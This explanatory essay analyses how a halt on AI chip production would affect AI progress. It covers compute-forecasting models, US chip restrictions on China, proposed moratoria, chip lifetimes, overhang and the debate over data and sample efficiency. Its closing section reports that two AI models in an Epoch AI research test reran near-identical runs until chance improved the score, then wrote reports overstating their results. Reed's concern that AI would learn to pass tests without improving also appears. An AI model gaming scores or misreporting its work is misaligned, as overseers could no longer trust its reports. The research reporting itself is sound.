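Estimates of the delay have to include two effects: methods improve more slowly, and training runs stop growing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the two together cut progress to a quarter of its old rate.

The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI research, gives a similar figure. In a forum post, one of its developers calculated the effect of stopping growth in training and experiment compute at different dates, using one set of assumptions about everything else.

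| When compute stops growing | AI automates coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps growing | 2030 | 2031 |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 2035 |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | 2044 or later |

The developer also explained the 2027 result with a simpler calculation. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year and human labor about twofold, and both growth rates are expected to fall by 2030. Interviews and surveys suggest that ten times as much experiment compute increases research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times as much coding labor increases it only two- or threefold. Growth in experiment compute therefore accounts for roughly 70 percent of the growth in research effort. Without it, software progress would gradually fall toward 30 percent of its expected rate, averaging about 50 percent over the first 12 years. Losing the growth in training compute as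 well would halve progress again.

The projected dates are less reliable than the overall pattern. Because existing chips stay in use, a halt takes years to have its full effect. A halt starting in 2029 would delay automated coding by about a year, because AI would already be close to it by then. The next stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, would still take about three times as long as it would without a halt. The threefold slowdown assumes that coding labor alone can never increase research effort more than 15-fold. If that limit were much higher, a late halt would cause less delay.

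In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give compute an even larger role. They measure capability by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months while compute also grew exponentially. They assume that methods improve only through experiment compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute therefore also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

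When applied to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that agents able to complete a month-long task half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that succeed 80 percent of the time are delayed by seven years, because more of the improvement they need falls in the slow period. Progress has sped up since this projection was made, so the delays are more informative than the dates.

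Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models use the same methods within each family but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it leveled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test the more contentious assumption that labor has no independent effect on the search for better methods.

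A full halt is more extreme than the slowdown they studied. Their formula implies that methods would keep improving, but ever more slowly. They estimate that efficiency now grows about 3.5-fold a year. If each doubling of efficiency doubles the effort needed for the next equal percentage gain, the growth rate would fall to 44 percent of its current level after one year, 29 percent after two and 14 percent after five. In the first worked example, it never fell below 44 percent because human labor kept growing and still contributed to research.

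These models agree that a halt would cause a substantial delay if AI does not take over its own research. If it does, and r stays above 1 on frozen chips, the delay could shrink to months. None of the calculations supports the claim that extra chips would make no difference because text has run out, but most of them leave out training data and so cannot test it.

### Measured inputs and guesses

The formulas can look more precise than their inputs. Most of the evidence in this table comes from the review in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

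| Input | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in labor | Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year | Counts all employees, not only researchers |
| Growth in compute | The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year | Does not show how many chips run experiments |
| Growth in efficiency | Estimates from about threefold to tenfold a year | Few reliable figures for training compute since 2024 |
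| Spending on AI labor for research | No public figures | OpenAI reported only that coding's share of research compute grew 100-fold in six months |
| Effect of better AI on research | Staff surveys | People may misjudge their own productivity |
| Elasticity of substitution | 2.58 or about zero | Depends on how one counts experiments |
| Exponents in Greenblatt's formula | Researchers' guesses about working with less compute | Nobody has tested them |

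The growth of staff and chips is the best measured input, though neither figure is exactly the quantity used in the models. Efficiency growth is inferred from other data, and Kaplan's disclosure that outsiders overestimate Anthropic's training compute suggests the estimate could be too low. The elasticity and the exponents, which matter most for a halt, are the least certain inputs.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say that experts disagree wildly about whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI would lead to runaway progress. A laboratory could learn a good deal by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and research compute and comparing their progress, though this would be expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests two cheaper alternatives. A laboratory could vary AI labor instead of human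 labor, or it could ask its managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

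## Evidence from chip restrictions and proposed halts

No government has stopped the production of AI chips, so nobody has tested these models directly. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the US effort to keep advanced chips out of China. Since 2022, Chinese labs have had far fewer chips than their US competitors but have trained on much the same web data.

### The restrictions on China

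In October 2022 the US government banned the sale to China of the most capable AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the equipment for making similar ones. Nvidia then designed slower versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, and the government banned those a year later. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to the ban. The policy loosened somewhat in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese buyers of the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that the controls are mainly meant to limit China's advanced AI, which needs enormous computing power, and only secondarily its chip industry.

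China's own chips have filled only part of the gap. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Memory is the main constraint for now. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it gets from Chinese factories in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

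*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings can use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips are inside. They put the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or 3 to 12 percent across the interval. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Most of the chips at Horinger are Ascend 910Cs. All the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 come to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 2 alone.

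China is much less short of data center capacity than of chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of capacity there, compared with 56 in the United States.

### How far behind Chinese models are

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Every model that set a new high on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that period was American. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that China would probably catch up in 2025.

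Estimates for 2026 are similar or a little lower. The US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. This measures the Chinese gap only indirectly, although the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In the most recent test, which covers hacking skills, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a model released in October by the Chinese company Moonshot matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. In July, the institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, and it thinks that estimate has broadly held.

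Measuring the gap between Chinese and American models on a single date can be misleading. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher at its launch than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) put it three points behind the best closed model. By early December, after several American releases, the gap was 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

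The size of the lag also depends on how it is measured, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models score 150 in January and 156 in June, and a Chinese model scores 153 in September. The lag is eight months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model has beaten, but three months if measured from the June model, which still scores higher. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and compare the lines.

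By any of these measures, the gap is smaller than the shortage of chips would suggest. If capability depended on compute alone, and the compute behind the best models grew fourfold a year, a laboratory with a fourteenth of the compute would be almost two years behind. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show how much Chinese developers have done with small training runs:

| Model | Country | Published | Training compute (operations) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
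|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

DeepSeek matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute. Three months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot came within five points of it with about a sixteenth of the compute, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. These figures exclude the compute used for experiments behind each model, and the compute American companies used for any models whose output the Chinese developers relied on.

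### Other sources of chips and knowledge

Chinese laboratories have also had more chips than the rules were meant to allow. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 A100s before the first ban, and DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 H800s. Smuggling adds to these stocks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. That sum would buy 100,000 H100s at roughly $30,000 each, which is more than Horinger's present capacity.

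Chinese companies can also rent chips they are not allowed to buy. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that remote use of even the newest chips in foreign data centers is unrestricted, and that nobody has published how much Chinese customers use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Legal imports could soon matter more than either route. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

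Some developers say they can now do without American chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

Knowledge reaches China more easily than chips do. The transformer, the Chinchilla rule and mixture of experts are all in published papers. Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, though how much this distillation contributed is disputed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason why Moonshot's K3 did poorly on hacking tasks compared with American models. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own work on the model's design. 佘 adds that Chinese progress does not depend entirely on distillation, because K3.1 Pro improved after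 American companies had strengthened their defenses against it. That evidence is fairly weak, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and would keep whatever K3 had already learned from American output.

### Why following takes fewer chips

A laboratory that trails the leader needs less compute to reach the same capability, because methods improve in the meantime. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Ho guesses, a laboratory seven months behind needs only about a quarter as much. At the highest estimate, 60-fold a year, it needs an eleventh.

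It also avoids many failed experiments. One estimate is that experiments took nine-tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If so, a competitor that learned which experiments had worked could avoid using much of that compute. Even a hint that an approach works is useful. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published little about how it had trained the model, but o1's performance showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

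None of this helps a laboratory that wants to go first. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the United States within three to five years at less than 20 percent. He said serving customers took up most of Alibaba's chips, while OpenAI could devote a great many to researching its next generation of models.

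A worldwide halt would probably slow progress more than China's small lag behind American companies suggests, because Chinese developers had better-equipped leaders to follow and their stock of chips kept growing throughout the restrictions. Chips may not explain the whole lag, since American companies also have more money to spend on staff and expert-made data. The Chinese case does show that developers can keep improving their models quickly with a small fraction of the leaders' training compute, provided that somebody else is ahead.

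### A shortage of Chinese text

Chinese developers also have less text in their own language to train on. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) puts Chinese at 1.3 percent of web content and English at nearly half. If the searchable web holds 510 trillion tokens, as Villalobos and colleagues estimated, about 7 trillion of them would be in Chinese, half of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Much of what people write in Chinese is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share it with outside developers. Some publishers have also begun to forbid AI training on their work.

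In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, farming, self-driving vehicles and robots. The plan therefore largely targets the shortage of coverage that worries Reed, which ordinary web text in any language would not fix.

Stan reports that Chinese experts warn the lack of data could prove as limiting as the lack of chips, and writes that no hardware workaround exists for the lack of data. The experts may be right, but Stan's claim about workarounds is too strong. Chinese models can learn mathematics, programming and most science from English text. The experiments with repeated and synthetic text also show that extra compute can partly replace missing text. A country short of both chips and text has less compute to spare for this, so the chip restrictions probably make the shortage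 of text worse.

The shortage of both chips and Chinese text also makes it harder to isolate the effect of chip restrictions. Chinese models lag on programming and mathematics too, where everyone has access to English material and automatic checks, so a lack of Chinese text is unlikely to explain this gap. A lack of chips is a more likely cause. On questions about Chinese law or medicine, researchers would have to separate the effects of the two shortages.

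### What the proposals would stop

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building new AI data centers and announced legislation to impose one. He cited job losses, harm to mental health and the danger that people could lose control of AI. The moratorium would stop construction in the United States, but existing data centers would keep running, including those that train new models, and factories would keep producing chips.

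Operators could also replace old chips in existing buildings. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100 and draws about 1.4 times as much power, so refitting a hall full of H100s would raise its capacity by about three-quarters with the same power supply. The moratorium would slow growth in American computing capacity, perhaps sharply, but it is far from a halt on new hardware.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, published a much broader draft of an international agreement, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Every model in the table above exceeded the cap. Governments would also have to bring all clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. An H100 does about 4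 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a hidden cluster of 16 would take about five years to reach the cap.

The draft would let data centers keep running existing models and let factories keep making AI chips under supervision, but it would ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Without that ban, the cap on training runs would be much less effective. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, then after two years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^26 now. Efficiency might improve more slowly under a cap, since some methods help only in large runs.

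| Proposal | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Construction of AI data centers in the United States | Training, chip production and construction abroad |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Use of existing models and supervised chip production |
| Knaan Harpaz | Production and sale of chips for training clusters | Research and training on existing chips |

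Only the last of the three is strictly a hardware halt. The agreement is the only one that would stop laboratories from improving their methods.

### How long installed chips last

A halt on production would eventually shrink the stock of chips, because nobody could replace those that fail. Cloud companies usually write off servers over five or six years in their accounts, but chips can work for longer. Meta reported that when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, or about 9 faults per 100 chips a year. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, about 60 percent of the stock would still work after five years and 40 percent after ten.

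The actual losses would probably be smaller. Operators can repair some faults, and under a halt they would have good reason to run their chips more gently and salvage parts. Most of the chips would also be fairly new when the halt began, because the world's supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, which means roughly 70 percent of the capacity at any moment is less than a year old. Laboratories could therefore keep training large models for years after the last new chip arrived.

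### Whether a halt stores up a jump

Some critics argue that restrictions to slow AI down are dangerous because progress would leap forward as soon as they ended. They call the stored-up potential an overhang, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if governments let them, mainly by using more training compute. The essay argues that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold.

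First, the restriction has to end suddenly, or a laboratory has to evade it. The restriction might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it in response to a foreign breakthrough. If it stays in force and nobody can evade it, what laboratories could do without it doesn't matter.

Second, progress has to catch up with where it would have been. In two simplified scenarios, a two-year pause either ends with an instant jump of two years, or progress resumes at its old rate and stays two years behind. AI Impacts expects something in between, and gives several reasons to doubt a full catch-up. A training run of 10^28 operations will go better if the laboratory has already learned from one of 10^27. A laboratory that paused would also miss some of the revenue, investors, staff, user data and help with research that new models bring.

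The size of the jump also depends on the government's choice of policy. Under a cap on training runs, factories keep producing chips, and companies can use them to serve customers. Three years of growth at the present rate would multiply the stock of chips by about 36. If the government then suddenly lifted the cap, a company could move many of those chips to a single training run far larger than any before. The cap would probably reduce demand for new chips, so 36 is an upper estimate.

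A ban on production would leave no such reserve. After three years the stock of chips would be no larger than at the start, and perhaps a quarter smaller. Laboratories would probably also have used up the slack in their existing chips by then. When the ban ended, new chips would arrive only as fast as factories could restart and make them.

Some potential for rapid progress would still build up during a halt. Researchers might find methods that work only with more compute, and engineers might design better chips. New human text would add little, since the web would have grown by only about 9 percent. AI Impacts notes that policies which raise the cost of compute clearly do not create an overhang of the usual kind, and a production ban works in much the same way. It suggests raising any cap on training gradually, so that laboratories never get permission for several years' growth at once.

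## Comparisons with human learning and the dispute over data for AI research

During a halt, laboratories would have good reason to look for methods that learn more from the data they already have. People have far greater sample efficiency than today's models, meaning that they learn more from the same amount of data. Some researchers reason that if a child can learn a language from so little data, a shortage need not hold AI back for long. Others reply that today's models depend on huge numbers of examples, and that nobody has recorded examples of most skilled work.

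### Words heard and tokens read

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. At that rate, a five-year-old has encountered somewhat more than 50 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies in which children of that age, after exposure to about 50 million words, handle grammar much as adults do.

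| Learner | Amount of language | Multiple of an adult's 200 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Child of five | About 50 million words | About a quarter |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | 1,500 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion tokens | 7,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion tokens | 74,000 |
| Leading models, by Patel's estimate | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | 50,000 to more than a million |

Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, which is right only toward the upper end of his range. But the gap is enormous even for DeepSeek-V3, and it has grown as models have improved.

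These figures leave out what people see and touch. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens when the other senses are included, which would shrink the gap to a few thousandfold or less. He doubts that the extra input explains much, because people who are blind or deaf from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. He also argues that deaf people who sign and read are exposed to far less language than hearing people. This argument is less convincing, since signing is language too.

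Physical skills show a similar gap. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that even counting 16 years of everyday experience, the teenager has used a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a human amount of language. Entrants train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The 2026 round adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

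The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Bazin and colleagues compared the best entries across several years, and GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one, came first. It scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 percent, and their pooled answers score 96 percent.

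Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. On a test of these constructions, a version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent. It was hardly better than chance at telling well-formed questions from badly formed ones, and training on 50 million words did not help. The comparison with children also favors the models. Most of them went over their text three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once, and much of that text was writing that no small child would encounter.

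Progress from year to year has been slow. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, used the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, as the baseline. In the 10-million-word track, the best entry scored 58.3 on a combined set of language tasks, one point more than GPT-BERT. In the 100-million-word track, the best entry scored 58.4, below GPT-BERT's 63.0. Many teams tried presenting the text in order of difficulty, as a child might meet it, but changes to the network or the training objective worked better. Adding images has not helped either, though only one team entered the image track in 2025, and the organizers think their own rules may have held its models back.

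The entrants were mostly small academic teams, so these results are a poor guide to what a leading laboratory could do. The experiments by Kim and colleagues on unlimited compute are more informative, and used 200 million tokens, about as much language as a person learns from. Their best methods helped about as much as having five times as much text. That is a large gain for one study, but almost all of the gap between models and people remains.

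The gap also depends on what one measures. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first challenge outscored Llama 2, which was trained on vastly more text, on the competition's own tests. Bazin and colleagues found that models learn most of their grammar from the first 10 million words. The trillions of tokens after that mainly provide knowledge and skills. They also provide in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that this ability did not develop reliably at BabyLM's scale, and cite earlier work in which it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least a dozen times as much language as a person encounters in childhood.

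### A proof of possibility or an inheritance

The optimistic reading is that the human brain proves some learning method can do a great deal with 200 million tokens, and engineers only have to find one. One objection is that evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps pretraining merely gives a model what a child inherits.

Patel replies that the genome is too small for a child to inherit anything like a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 percent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something closer to the settings and goals of the learning process, and that the child does the learning.

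However, a small amount of inborn knowledge can save a lot of data. Suppose a learner has to work out which of a million possible grammars its parents use, and each informative sentence rules out half of those that remain. It needs 20 sentences. If it is born with a rule that excludes all but 16 grammars, it needs four. The rule might take very little space in the genome. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must have inborn constraints of this kind because the speech they hear fits too many grammars. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted him, because models trained on as many words as a child encounters still fall short. They also conclude that this failure doesn't prove him right.

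Evolution also doesn't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill. A pretrained model has already absorbed far more than any person, yet Patel observes that it still needs examples from hundreds of experts to learn work that an educated adult picks up from one teacher. Some readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay object that he is measuring the wrong thing. One points out that people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token, and that a model can learn a new language from material in its prompt faster than a person could. This is a fair point about short tasks, but it is less relevant to a job that takes months to learn, because current models keep little of what they learned in a prompt after the conversation ends.

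The Chinchilla formula suggests that larger networks alone won't close the gap in learning efficiency, even though the brain has about 100 trillion connections and Patel guesses that leading models have only about 5 trillion parameters. For the run of 10^26 operations discussed earlier, the formula gives a loss 0.063 above the minimum, of which 0.029 is due to the limited amount of text. An infinitely large network would remove the rest, but this would reduce the text needed to reach the original loss by a factor of only about eight, close to Patel's own figure of ten.

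Both readings therefore leave room for a much better learning method, but they differ on how hard it is to find. Progress so far has been slow. In Patel and Han's experiment, six years of better recipes reduced the text needed for a given score by about half. At that rate, closing a 50,000-fold gap would take nearly a century. For AI to learn as efficiently as people any time soon, researchers need either a different kind of method or a great deal of help from AI. Both would probably take many experiments, so a hardware halt could delay the solution to the data problem.

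### Work that nobody has recorded

Laboratories currently make up for poor sample efficiency by buying examples. Patel describes job listings from the data companies Mercor and Surge for people who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic merger reviews, and consultants who draft market research. For each skill, he says, hundreds of experts write examples and grading guides and explain their reasoning. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

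Patel thinks AI can still be useful and profitable despite this. A company can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions, so it can afford to spend far more on training than anyone would spend training one employee. That spending is worthwhile for common tasks, but jobs full of unfamiliar problems are harder to train for in advance, and he expects demand for human software engineers to be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

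Reed (2026), who argued that most tasks leave no usable record, doubts that money can buy the missing examples quickly. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, the original title of his essay, he imagines a laboratory with today's chips and researchers trying to build a coding model in a world where the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have to spend tens of billions of hours producing the training material. He argues that laboratories are now in that position for most kinds of work.

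The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. An AI system working in isolation would have to judge its own progress by tests, and Reed fears that it would learn to pass them without getting better at the work. He cites a finding that even in programming, where tests are unusually good, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept. A test of whether an AI could run a restaurant would be much less reliable.

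Reed argues that some facts do not exist until a market produces them, and he illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour strategy board game. He spends weeks preparing a plan, and the other players make it worthless within minutes. People face this problem too. An entrepreneur has to launch a product to find out whether it sells, but learns something after only one or two attempts. Reed's argument shows that an AI would need some contact with the market, but not that it would need more than a person does.

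The amount of real-world data needed matters because collecting it by deploying AI throughout the economy, as Reed proposes, requires chips. A halt on new hardware would slow laboratories' data collection, so it could still delay superintelligence considerably even if Reed is right about what is missing.

He also expects missing data to slow AI research itself. He told Transformer that the field depends on skills people learn by experience, such as designing experiments, managing huge computing clusters and judging which ideas are promising. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts can use it but have never put it into words. As an example from chip manufacturing, he imagines every employee of TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, wearing a camera and narrating the job. He thinks it would take months to gather enough recordings, that the first attempt to train on them would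 fail, and that delays like these could add several years to an AI takeoff. This example is less relevant to a hardware halt, though, because a feedback loop that runs on existing chips does not need AI to make new ones.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds training environments for leading AI developers. The company needs expert attackers to build realistic tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods and that rushing the process produces "slop". His observations concern today's methods, which need many carefully prepared tasks per skill. A method that learned from a few messy examples would need fewer experts.

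### Davidson's answer

In his September 2026 reply to the sceptics, Davidson says he expects laboratories to automate AI research first. The automated researchers would then set off a software intelligence explosion and, during it, develop a far more efficient learning method. AI would learn the thousands of other jobs in the economy only after that, when it would need no more examples of each job than a person does.

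His case depends on distinguishing a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but the AlphaZero method works for both games. Developers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people have used it to work on string theory. A method that automated researchers develop on digital tasks should likewise work on other tasks.

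The examples show that a method can work in a new field, but Davidson's argument also requires it to work there with little data. The transformer can control robots, yet Patel notes that millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for complex, open-ended tasks, while a person can learn to steer a robot arm remotely within hours. The examples are also famous because they succeeded, and researchers have presumably tried many other designs that worked in only one field.

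Reed objects that an isolated laboratory could not tell which learning methods were best without testing them on varied real problems. Davidson's proposal addresses much of this objection. Researchers would develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as a complicated online game, specialist accounting software or an antiquated government computer system. They would add a few physical tasks and keep only the methods that transferred. This comparison requires data from only a sample of jobs. However, Davidson is unsure that training from scratch will ever become as efficient as human learning. He is more hopeful about improving in-context learning, and also suggests synthetic data and entirely new designs as possibilities.

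Once such a method exists, he thinks the remaining data could arrive quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience. Companies may refuse to share what gives them an advantage, but he expects that AI developers could pay them well or train a private model for each. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion. But 300 years of simultaneous recordings cover only four months of events. They would include thousands of sales calls but would not follow any factory from planning permission to profit. Skills that depend on slow results would therefore take longer to learn, as they do for people.

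#### Data better than the best people produce

Davidson accepts that data shortages would slow the explosion itself in two ways. The first concerns quality. Laboratories have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts, with OpenAI reportedly hiring former investment bankers to build financial models. These methods rely on existing skill, so once an AI is better than the best experts, nobody can supply it with better examples. The AI can still make its own by thinking for longer or by setting itself tasks whose results it can check, but this costs more.

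He argues that this would delay an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because every stage would take longer by the same proportion. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still speeds up.

The conclusion changes if the slowdown grows with each improvement. If the first improvement takes 1.5 times as long, the second 2.25 times and the third 3.4 times, each one takes 18 months and the acceleration disappears. In the economic models, a growing slowdown lowers r, while a constant one leaves it unchanged. Davidson gives no measurement showing which is more likely. A constant slowdown is plausible in mathematics, because a program can check proofs mechanically regardless of their quality. The slowdown could well grow in fields where better work takes longer to judge. His best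 evidence for a small effect is that data in many areas has already come close to expert quality, apparently without slowing progress there.

#### New techniques without a literature

Davidson calls the second delay a paradigm tax. He defines the start of the explosion as the point where a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He expects AI to reach that point while still learning less efficiently than people, by relying on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about today's techniques. If it then invents a replacement for the transformer, none of that material will cover the new design. A write-up by the inventor would not be enough, because current models learn a concept from seeing it used in many contexts. AI that had matched people on existing techniques might therefore fall behind them on the ones it invents.

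Laboratories could respond by generating many examples of each new technique, or by improving how models learn from a few documents. Either would take time and chips. Davidson thinks the shortage of writing about new techniques will stop being a handicap once models learn efficiently enough to master a technique without it. But the handicap is greatest in the research that would remove it, because models would have read the least about a learning method that differs greatly from today's.

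He would be surprised if the two delays together made the explosion take more than twice as long. This estimate is a judgment, not a calculation. It seems reasonable if the delays stay constant, but much too low if they compound.

#### Before the explosion

Davidson concedes much more about the period before AI takes over its own research, writing that data shortages might significantly delay that step. AI developers have plenty of code but few records of good research judgment. If reinforcement learning on one task continues to help only a little with others, developers may have to record their researchers' screens and build training environments for most parts of the job.

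He and the sceptics are therefore close to agreement on the next stage. AI companies can observe AI research more easily than any other occupation, which favors Davidson's view. They employ the experts, own the records and see the failures. Reed himself grants that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. Companies would keep this advantage during a hardware halt, since recording researchers takes few chips, although training on the recordings and testing the results would take more.

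### Asking AI to invent a training method

Epoch AI tested directly whether models can do research that their training data does not contain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were trained too early for their data to include the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and was told to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared each model's improvement with the one SDPO's human inventors had achieved.

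| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15 percent of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | Highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO, then gave it up after several failed experiments |

GPT-5.6 Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35 percent of the gain, but it made training much slower, so Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and got the lower figure. Even that smaller improvement seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that overstated their results.

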